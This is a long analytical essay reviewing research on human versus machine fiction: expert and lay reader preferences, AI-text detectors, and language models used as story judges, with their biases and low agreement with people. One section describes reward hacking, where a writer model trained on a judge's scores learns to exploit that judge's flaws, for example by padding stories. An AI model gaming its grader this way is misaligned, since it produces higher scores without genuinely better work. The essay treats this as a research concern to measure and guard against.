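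The detector's score indicates little beyond whether a human or a machine wrote the text. It flagged 97% of the prompted texts as machine-written and none of the human ones. The score's reported effect on the experts' quality choices converts to an odds ratio of 0.13, the same as in the direct comparison of human and machine texts. The 16.4% is therefore best read as the share of the experts' preference for human writing that clichés can account for. Adding two other features of style raised that share to 25.4%, which leaves about three quarters of the preference unexplained.

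The fall to 1.3% is also less informative than it looks, because the detector flagged only about one of the 30 fine-tuned texts, leaving very little variation in its scores for clichés to explain. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon conclude that the experts changed their verdict because fine-tuning removed clichés and other recognisable habits. That is plausible, but the statistics can't establish it. The researchers could have tested it by removing the clichés from the prompted texts and asking the experts to choose again.

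### What 450 words leave out

The study tested how well people and models can turn a given scene into prose in someone else's style. The description listed the original author's events in order, so the task didn't require deciding what should happen next or how a story should end. The human writers also had to set aside their own voices, which might have been their main advantage.

The researchers argue that a short passage isolates the voice and style that an author must sustain throughout a book. This is reasonable, since a novel made of bad passages is unlikely to be good, but writing each passage well doesn't guarantee that the whole novel will succeed. A 450-word passage can show a lighthouse keeper opening a letter, but not whether the letter still matters 200 pages later.

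*StoryScope* (2026) found differences between human and machine fiction that would be hard to see in such a short text. The machine stories explained their themes more openly and usually followed a single line of events with few loose ends. The human stories moved around more in time and place and had more subplots. A scene with a prescribed order of events leaves little room for these differences. In *a simple question about ai and art*, the newsletter writer benmauk asks why nearly all attempts to show that AI can write literature rely on short excerpts and on models trained to imitate particular authors.

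A quiz in *The New York Times* in March 2026 has the same weakness. More than 86,000 readers compared short human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite this as independent support for their findings. But according to the blog post *AI or Humans?* (mleddy, 2026), the quiz had only five pairs, and Claude had chosen the human passages before writing its own versions. The blogger thought some of the human passages weren't especially good. Five pairs are weak evidence about human writing in general, however many people read them. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) adds that such short passages don't require sustained coherence, and predicts that longer ones would favour human writers.

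*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about longer reading. In this study, 15 avid readers compared published English translations of 15 recent novels with machine translations. Two people read each book's opening, about 8,000 words, in both versions, and a day later compared the same text in passages of about 300 words.

After reading the whole excerpt, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, or 63%. With the short passages, they preferred it in 522 of 772, or 68%. Only the second result was statistically significant, mainly because it included far more comparisons. Reading at length therefore didn't increase the human translators' advantage, contrary to FlowingData's prediction. An original novel might give a different result, because a translator doesn't have to invent or sustain the plot.

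The study's readers marked good and bad phrases throughout, and the quality of the machine translations varied more within a book than that of the human ones. A single 450-word excerpt would miss this variation and might come from one of the better parts of a machine translation. Researchers who use short texts could take several passages from the same long work and report how much the ratings vary.

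### Explaining conflicting results by reader

Marco and colleagues looked for types of reader among the 101 people who had rated the 1,471 stories in their five collections. They computed 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, range of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a program to use the differences in these features between two stories to predict which one the reader had rated higher. They then measured how much each program relied on each feature.

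The researchers grouped readers whose programs relied on similar features and found two profiles. One group consisted mostly of general readers, for whom the important features were sentence length and complexity, variety of vocabulary and readability. The other consisted mostly of critics and professional writers, for whom the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more. Literature students fell into both groups. The groups roughly matched the readers' expertise, even though the programs had no information about their training.

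They propose that studies reach conflicting results because machine writing suits one kind of reader better than the other. In four of the collections, the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the machine's text varied enormously:

| Human texts | Readers | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by average writers | Business students | 58% |
| Stories by writing students | Literature students | 23% |
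| Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | Critics and scholars | 13% |
| Stories from *The New Yorker* | Critics and writers | 2% |

The readers become more expert down the table, but so do the human writers. The business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories, and the critics might have preferred the machine's synopses to those of average writers. The machines differ too, and the one that did best against human writers, in the first row, was a small language model far less capable than GPT-4, the model Pron easily beat. The skill of the human writers probably explains much of the pattern.

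The profiles have a related weakness because each collection had its own readers. In the last collection, the human story won almost every comparison, so any feature that distinguished *New Yorker* prose from machine prose would help predict every judge's choices, even if no judge noticed that feature. The programs may have sorted the readers partly by what they had read. The same problem affects the regression on five-sentence stories.

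The importance scores also don't show whether a reader liked or disliked a feature. Marco and colleagues inferred this from the average features of the texts each group preferred, and humans wrote nearly all of the texts the critics preferred. They acknowledge that their evidence is observational, and that establishing causes would take experiments that change one feature at a time. For instance, researchers could give critics and general readers two versions of the lighthouse story that differ only in sentence length.

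### Do experts see more, or want something else?

The disagreement may arise because experts notice faults and strengths that general readers miss. Another possible explanation is that experts have learned one taste among several, in which case general readers who prefer smoother or simpler prose are not making a mistake.

The style comparison is some of the best evidence for the first view. Readers could see the original passage and only had to choose the version closer to it, so personal taste should have mattered less than in the quality comparison. With prompted models, the experts chose the human version about 71% of the time, while the general readers were almost evenly split. The experts apparently noticed differences that the general readers missed or didn't think important. General readers could recognise style when the match was closer, since they chose the fine-tuned models' versions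 80% of the time. However, the researchers had no independent measure of which version was closer. A stronger test would be to include another passage by the original author among the choices and see which group picked it more often.

Experts also objected to the same things without consulting one another. Two disliked the comparison of dull weeks to an overcooked noodle, and two others criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. This agreement shows that they were responding to something specific in the text, but not that other readers ought to mind it.

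The experts' shared background supports the second view. All 28 were aged between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, most had attended similar programmes, and they had also written the human texts. In interviews with Chakrabarty and Dhillon, one said that students arrive having read "all the same books", and another compared the uniformity of AI writing to that of American writing programmes. Experts who dislike explanation and reward a distinctive voice are applying standards that such programmes adopted at different times. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes a shift from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the following decades.

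The experts' high agreement doesn't show which of these views is right, since they may agree because of a shared insight or a shared habit. The general readers' low agreement is evidence against treating them as one group with a common taste that differs from the experts'. They probably include people with different preferences and some who weren't reading carefully.

The experts were not always confident in their own standards. One expert, after learning that they had sometimes preferred the machine's writing, told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that they had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Critics make a similar complaint about general readers. The expert's remark also suggests that comparing short passages one after another can push trained readers towards smooth prose.

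Two readers can disagree because only one notices a feature, or because both notice it and only one minds it. The reader who complained about the Wallace imitation noticed the long sentences and disliked them, which is a difference of taste. A reader who enjoys a machine's story about magical stamps because they haven't seen the other versions lacks information that the experts had. Researchers could test for this by pointing out a fault that experts have found, such as an overexplained ending, and asking general readers to judge the story again. Readers who changed their minds had probably missed the fault. Those who agreed that the ending was overexplained but still liked it wanted something different from the experts. Researchers would also need to point out invented faults, to account for people who change their answer just because an expert disagrees.

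It is still unclear whether experts' ratings are affected by recognising a machine's work. Ferstler and colleagues found that readers tended to prefer whichever translation they believed was human, although they correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases. But readers may have preferred a translation first and then assumed it was human.

Whose judgment should count also depends on what the assessment is for. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon wanted to know whether machine imitations could compete with authors' books, a question that matters in copyright cases. They give weight to general readers because they are more like book buyers. That is sensible for a question about sales, although book buyers usually know the author's name and choose a whole book. Trained editors are more relevant when a literary magazine is deciding what to publish, because the magazine applies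 their standards.

Even for a question about sales, "general readers" is too broad a group. Someone who reads thrillers every week may have firm, well-informed views about them without any training in writing. Ferstler and colleagues recruited people who read at least 12 books a year and matched them to their preferred genres where they could. A study of machine-written romances could do the same and report regular romance readers' verdicts separately from critics' verdicts.

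## Language models as judges

Critics and regular readers are expensive to consult. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade the same 4,160 image captions. ChatGPT's grades cost $11.67, while the students' grades cost $6,480 and took them an average of 54 hours each. The saving is worthwhile only if a model's grades resemble those of the people it replaces.

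### Scoring, comparing and repeating

In the simplest method, the model scores a text against a rubric. A researcher gives it a story, a definition of one quality and a scale. For the lighthouse story, the researcher might define surprise as an unexpected turn that the story has prepared for, and ask for a score from 1 to 5 with a short reason. Asking about several qualities at once takes fewer prompts, but one score can influence the next. Almog and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT sometimes gave identical grades and justifications when it graded three criteria together, so they asked about each one separately.

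The wording of the rubric also affects the scores. *CLIN*, the study of 200 short Persian texts, paraphrased the rubric questions and had the same models score the texts again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's old and new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 for fluency (the variety of ideas in a text) and 0.36 for elaboration. DeepSeek-V3's originality scores were steadier, at 0.64. Two researchers with equally sensible prompts could therefore rank the same texts quite differently.

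Alternatively, the model can read two stories and choose the better one. This avoids the need to interpret a rating scale, but researchers have to show each pair in both orders in case the model favours whichever story comes first. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges using people's written critiques, shows each of the 2,480 test pairs in LitBench in both orders and averages the accuracy over the 4,960 verdicts. A judge that always chose the first story would score exactly 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Reporting how often the verdict changes with the order also helps, because it distinguishes this judge from one that scores 50% by being consistently right about half the pairs and consistently wrong about the rest.

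Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a score of 3 one time and 4 the next. Averaging several runs reduces this chance variation but does not remove a preference that appears every time. A panel of different models offers more variety than repeated runs of one model. The models can vote, or read one another's scores and revise their own in a debate.

### Training a judge on people's choices

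A trained judge learns from pairs of stories in which people preferred one to the other. One common approach, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each story a score, s, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Some language models are trained to judge stories by giving each one a score. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one story to the other. If story A scores 2 and story B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person would choose A is 73%. Training adjusts the model so that the stories people chose get higher scores. A single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 5 to every score would not change the predictions. Other trained judges, called generative judges, write out a verdict instead of producing a number.

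Fein and colleagues trained judges of both kinds on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories. On the LitBench test pairs, each agreed with the human preference 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best untrained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That difference is about 124 pairs, too many to be explained by chance. Because the training and test stories came from the same forum, some of the advantage may come from learning what its users vote for. But an online study found that the trained judges also agreed with people about new machine-written stories, which suggests they had learned something more general. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, and a current untrained model might do better.

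### Full marks for every machine story

An untrained judge did much worse in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. The researchers took 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) write 20 stories each, using a different set of prompts from the same forum. The judge, Meta's open model Llama 3.3, scored every story on 11 qualities, one per request. The researchers ran the scoring three times, making 6,600 requests in total.

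The human raters were 115 volunteers, who gave 441 sets of ratings on the same qualities without knowing who had written the stories. They included professors, students and people outside universities. Seventy-three had a degree, 105 were native Italian speakers and 25 had never used a language model. The researchers didn't select them for literary training, so most were probably general readers. The table shows the average scores out of 5.

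| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Llama 3.3: human stories | Llama 3.3: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
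| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The human raters saw little difference between the two groups of stories. Only authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, both in favour of the machine stories. The language model judge gave all 100 machine stories full marks on six qualities, including creativity, so those scores can't be used to rank the five models or their stories.

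The judge favoured the machine stories significantly on all 11 qualities, which the researchers call a strong bias. On creativity, however, the judge's gap (0.10) was no wider than the people's (0.11), and it was significant only because the judge's scores hardly varied. The bias is clearer on novelty, where the gap was 0.70 for the judge and 0.15 for the people. Averaged over all 11 qualities, the judge favoured the machine stories by 0.40 points, while the people favoured them by 0.14.

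The judge's prompt may explain some of the high scores. The scale ran from poor to excellent, but the prompt also defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality being scored. A competent story can show clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. Stricter definitions, or comparisons between pairs of stories, might have spread the scores out.

The researchers describe the bias as self-preference, but Llama 3.3 hadn't written any of the stories. Their result shows a preference for machine writing in general, or for some feature that these machine stories shared, such as polish. The language-model judges in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study of five-sentence stories had a similar preference. True self-preference is a model favouring its own output over other models', as *Play Favorites* found with some judges. To tell the two apart, researchers could have several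 models write stories and then have each model judge all of them. A judge with self-preference would rate its own stories higher than the other judges did.

### Agreement about the human stories

Llama 3.3's scores agreed only weakly with people's ratings even among the 100 human stories, where overrating machine stories would not affect the ranking. The Kendall correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. None of the 11 correlations was above 0.31, and four were not statistically significant.

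Each story had only about two human ratings, which limits how high these figures could go. If these raters were as inconsistent as the HANNA workers, even a judge that matched the average reader's opinion exactly would reach a Kendall correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.5. Compared with that range, 0.23 for creativity is weak but not hopeless, while 0.01 for surprise is a clear failure. The creativity figure is also based on few distinctions between stories, because the judge deducted only about ten points in total from the 100 human stories.

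The judge's creativity ratings also seem to have measured something different from people's. People's ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and had no correlation with surprise.

Stories that were harder for Llama 3.3 itself to predict got lower scores on all 11 qualities, even novelty and originality. Authorship could explain some of this, because machine stories got the highest scores and tend to be easy for a model to predict. But the researchers found a similar pattern among the human stories alone when they measured predictability with a smaller model.

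The seven computed measures were no better at matching people's ratings. The Creativity Index correlated at most 0.11 with any of the 11 qualities, and stories whose sentences differed more in meaning tended to get slightly lower ratings. Among the human stories, readers gave higher ratings to those with more compressible grammar and less varied vocabulary. A preference for longer stories might explain this, since longer texts compress better and repeat more words, but templates-per-token, which should also rise with length, was negatively related to the ratings. Among the machine stories, only the measure of difference between sentences had correlations stronger than 0.2, and they were negative.

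The comparison between people and the judge has other weaknesses. Raters could read the stories in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, and its translations may have hidden differences in style. The human and machine stories also came from different prompts. Llama 3.3 is older and weaker than the five models whose stories it judged, so the results are better evidence about this judge and this prompt than about language models in general.

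### From the Torrance tests to GPT-5

In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues turned each of their 14 Torrance tests into a detailed prompt and had three models of the time apply the tests to the 48 stories that experts had assessed. The correlations between the models' assessments and the experts' were close to zero. The models' assessments did not reflect even the experts' strong preference for the *New Yorker* stories, although a judge that could only recognise those stories would have agreed with the experts fairly well.

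Model judges have improved since then. By 2025, Claude 3.5 could rank 75% of pairs of machine-written stories in the same order as experts when Li, Zhu and colleagues gave it a published story for comparison. The results in *CLIN* depended more on which quality was being judged. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the Persian texts using the same questionnaire as five people. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's scores and the people's.

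| Quality | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The people's average creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.49. Even a perfect judge's correlation with them would be only about the square root of that, or 0.70, and these models reached roughly half of that on human texts. Emotion and attractiveness were harder to judge. Showing the models texts that people had already scored generally reduced agreement, as did asking them to compare each text with a reference. This last result conflicts with Li, Zhu and colleagues' success with short stories. Perhaps a full published story gives a model more to compare against than another short text, which in this collection was often a single sentence.

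A simple count of the different content words in a text also matched people's ratings of elaboration better than the models did, with a correlation of 0.67. On the human texts, it was significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest single judge overall. *CLIN* cites earlier research that found models more consistent as judges but weaker on judgments that depend on culture or context.

Some of the more favourable evidence comes from Saakyan and colleagues, who asked five recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find the phrases in a passage that professional writers had marked as novel. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the writers' choices that it found. GPT-5 scored 41 out of 100, and random choices scored about 10. A perfect score would require matching every writer's personal taste, so 41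 is respectable. The models were much worse at finding phrases that didn't fit their context, with GPT-5 scoring about 14, compared with 2 for random choices.

The researchers then tested whether the phrases GPT-5 marked as novel could predict which of two passages experts would prefer. They used 450 comparisons in which experts chose between a trained writer's imitation of a famous author and a machine's. For each passage, they divided the number of marked phrases by the number of words. The difference in this rate between the two passages predicted the experts' preference with an odds ratio of 1.88, compared with 1.66 for the Creativity Index. Adding the Creativity Index to GPT-5's measure did not significantly improve the prediction.

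This result is encouraging for model judges, but the advantage over counting n-grams is small. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals that largely overlap, at about 1.1 to 3.1 for GPT-5's count and 1.0 to 2.7 for the Creativity Index. Every pair also had one human and one machine passage, so a count that only distinguished human from machine writing would have predicted the experts' choices too. Comparing pairs of human passages would be a stricter test.

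GPT-5 also counted phrases that seemed out of place. This count did not predict the experts' preferences at all, but in 450 comparisons by ordinary users of a website that compares chatbots, users tended to prefer the passage with fewer such phrases. GPT-5's idea of what sounds wrong may be closer to general readers' than to the experts'.

### Why agreement among models isn't enough

Researchers sometimes support a model's scores by showing that other models give similar ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, had five models score 950 responses by a small language model to open-ended prompts. The judges rated each response for quality and novelty, and each of 95 sets of ten responses for diversity. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.65 for novelty, 0.59 for quality and 0.39 for diversity. All five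 judges gave the same novelty score to only 8% of the responses and the same quality score to only 7%. Gemini 3 Flash rated diversity between 0.6 and 1.2 points higher on average than each of the other judges.

Nobody compared these scores with human ratings, and Chen and colleagues point out that agreement among models measures consistency, not correctness. Four of the five judges also come from OpenAI and may have similar training data. If they all mistake ornate description for originality, their scores will agree but still be wrong.

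A panel can even gain less from judges that agree more. Suppose n judges each have a correlation of r with people's ratings and a correlation of ρ with one another. Their average score then has this correlation with people:

correlation of the panel with people = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

If five judges each have a correlation of 0.35 with people and 0.8 with one another, the panel's correlation with people is only 0.38. If their correlation with one another is 0.2, the panel's correlation with people is 0.58, because more of the judges' individual mistakes cancel out. High agreement among individually poor judges is therefore a sign that they share the same mistakes.

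When Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 voted as a panel on the Persian texts, their correlation with people's judgments of creativity was 0.31. A panel of three weaker models reached 0.42. In a debate, where the stronger three could comment on one another's scores and change their own, they reached 0.37. On attractiveness, no panel got above 0.12. Neither voting nor debate consistently improved on the best single model, as we would expect if the models shared many of their mistakes. A panel would also do little to reduce the bias that Haverals and Martin found towards texts labelled as human, because all 13 of their models had it.

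### When a judge's score becomes the target

Developers can also use a judge to train the model that writes. The model writes several stories, the judge scores them, and training makes the features shared by high-scoring stories more likely. This also reinforces any mistake the judge makes. If the judge gives higher scores to longer stories, the model may learn to pad its stories with repeated description. A judge like Llama 3.3, which gave every machine story full marks for creativity, could not help the model become more creative, because training needs some stories to score higher than others.

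In work on short stories, for example, Deshpande and colleagues guarded against such side effects by matching the lengths of their training pairs, so that a model rewarded for diversity wouldn't learn to write less.

Chen and colleagues measured a similar trade-off, but they searched for better prompts instead of training a model. They looked for ten standing instructions that would make a small model's responses differ as much as possible from one another and from its usual responses. For comparison, they adapted an existing search program, GEPA, and varied how heavily it penalised low quality. The scores are out of 5, and a quality score of 3 means a competent response that follows the prompt.

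| Search method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, no penalty for low quality | 2.69 | 4.69 | 4.18 |
| GEPA, small penalty | 3.50 | 2.64 | 3.00 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 3.62 | 3.54 | 3.52 |

Without a penalty, the search found responses that were very different but incompetent. The search targeted a computed measure of difference rather than a judge's opinion, but the danger is the same, because bad writing can also be different.

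Chen and colleagues' method accepted an instruction only if a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the resulting responses highly enough. In the later check with five judges, gpt-oss-20b also gave the finished responses the highest average quality score, 0.25 points above Gemini 3 Flash's average and 0.71 above GPT-5.4's. It may give high scores in general, or the search may have found instructions that suited it. The researchers could test this by asking all five judges to score the small model's ordinary responses as well. If gpt-oss-20b scored those higher than the other judges did by similar margins, the search probably didn't exploit it.

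Computed scores are just as easy to exploit. A list of unrelated nouns would score very well on the count of different content words, even though that count closely matched people's ratings of elaboration. The researchers therefore designed a separate check, which compares how predictable a text is with how predictable it is after slight corruption. Corruption makes a good sentence much harder to predict but has little effect on a random list.

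*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* warns that training on judges' scores without human supervision could make each generation of models write more uniformly. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't train any models to test it. A direct test would have people who took no part in the training compare stories the model wrote before and after it. If the judge's scores rose but the readers didn't think the stories had improved, the model would have learned only how to get higher scores from the judge.

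### Writing for a machine grader

People may also write differently when they know a model will judge them. Almog and colleagues tested this in November 2024 by paying 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 everyday photographs. They told 103 writers that a person would grade their captions and the other 105 that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other's grader. Both groups had to write captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned its writer an extra dollar.

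Both ChatGPT and the three graduate students then graded every caption out of 9.

| | Told a person would grade | Told ChatGPT would grade |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from people | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Human graders gave higher scores to captions by people who had expected an AI grader, while ChatGPT gave higher scores to captions by people who had expected a human. The human graders' preference came partly from length. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from them but only half a point from ChatGPT. With length held constant, both gave higher scores to the captions by people who had expected a human grader.

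The human graders gave higher marks to captions with pasted text, and the writers who expected ChatGPT pasted about twice as often. When the researchers analysed pasted and unpasted captions separately, the human grades no longer differed significantly between the groups, but ChatGPT still gave higher grades to the writers who had expected a person.

Pasted text is a reasonable sign of outside help, though it doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot. When the researchers asked, 13 people admitted using a tool like ChatGPT. When offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 said it would.

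The difference in pasting is less certain than the number of captions suggests. The 26 people who pasted text into 18 or more of their 20 captions account for about three quarters of all the pasting. The researchers report a p-value below 0.0001, but their test appears to treat each caption as independent. If a few habitual pasters landed in one group by chance, they could produce much of the difference, so a test that counted people instead of captions would give a far less decisive result.

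Captions are also much shorter than stories, and they have to be accurate. Fiction writers might care more about the work itself, or gain more from a chatbot's help. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with short stories and asking readers who don't know about the two groups to judge them.
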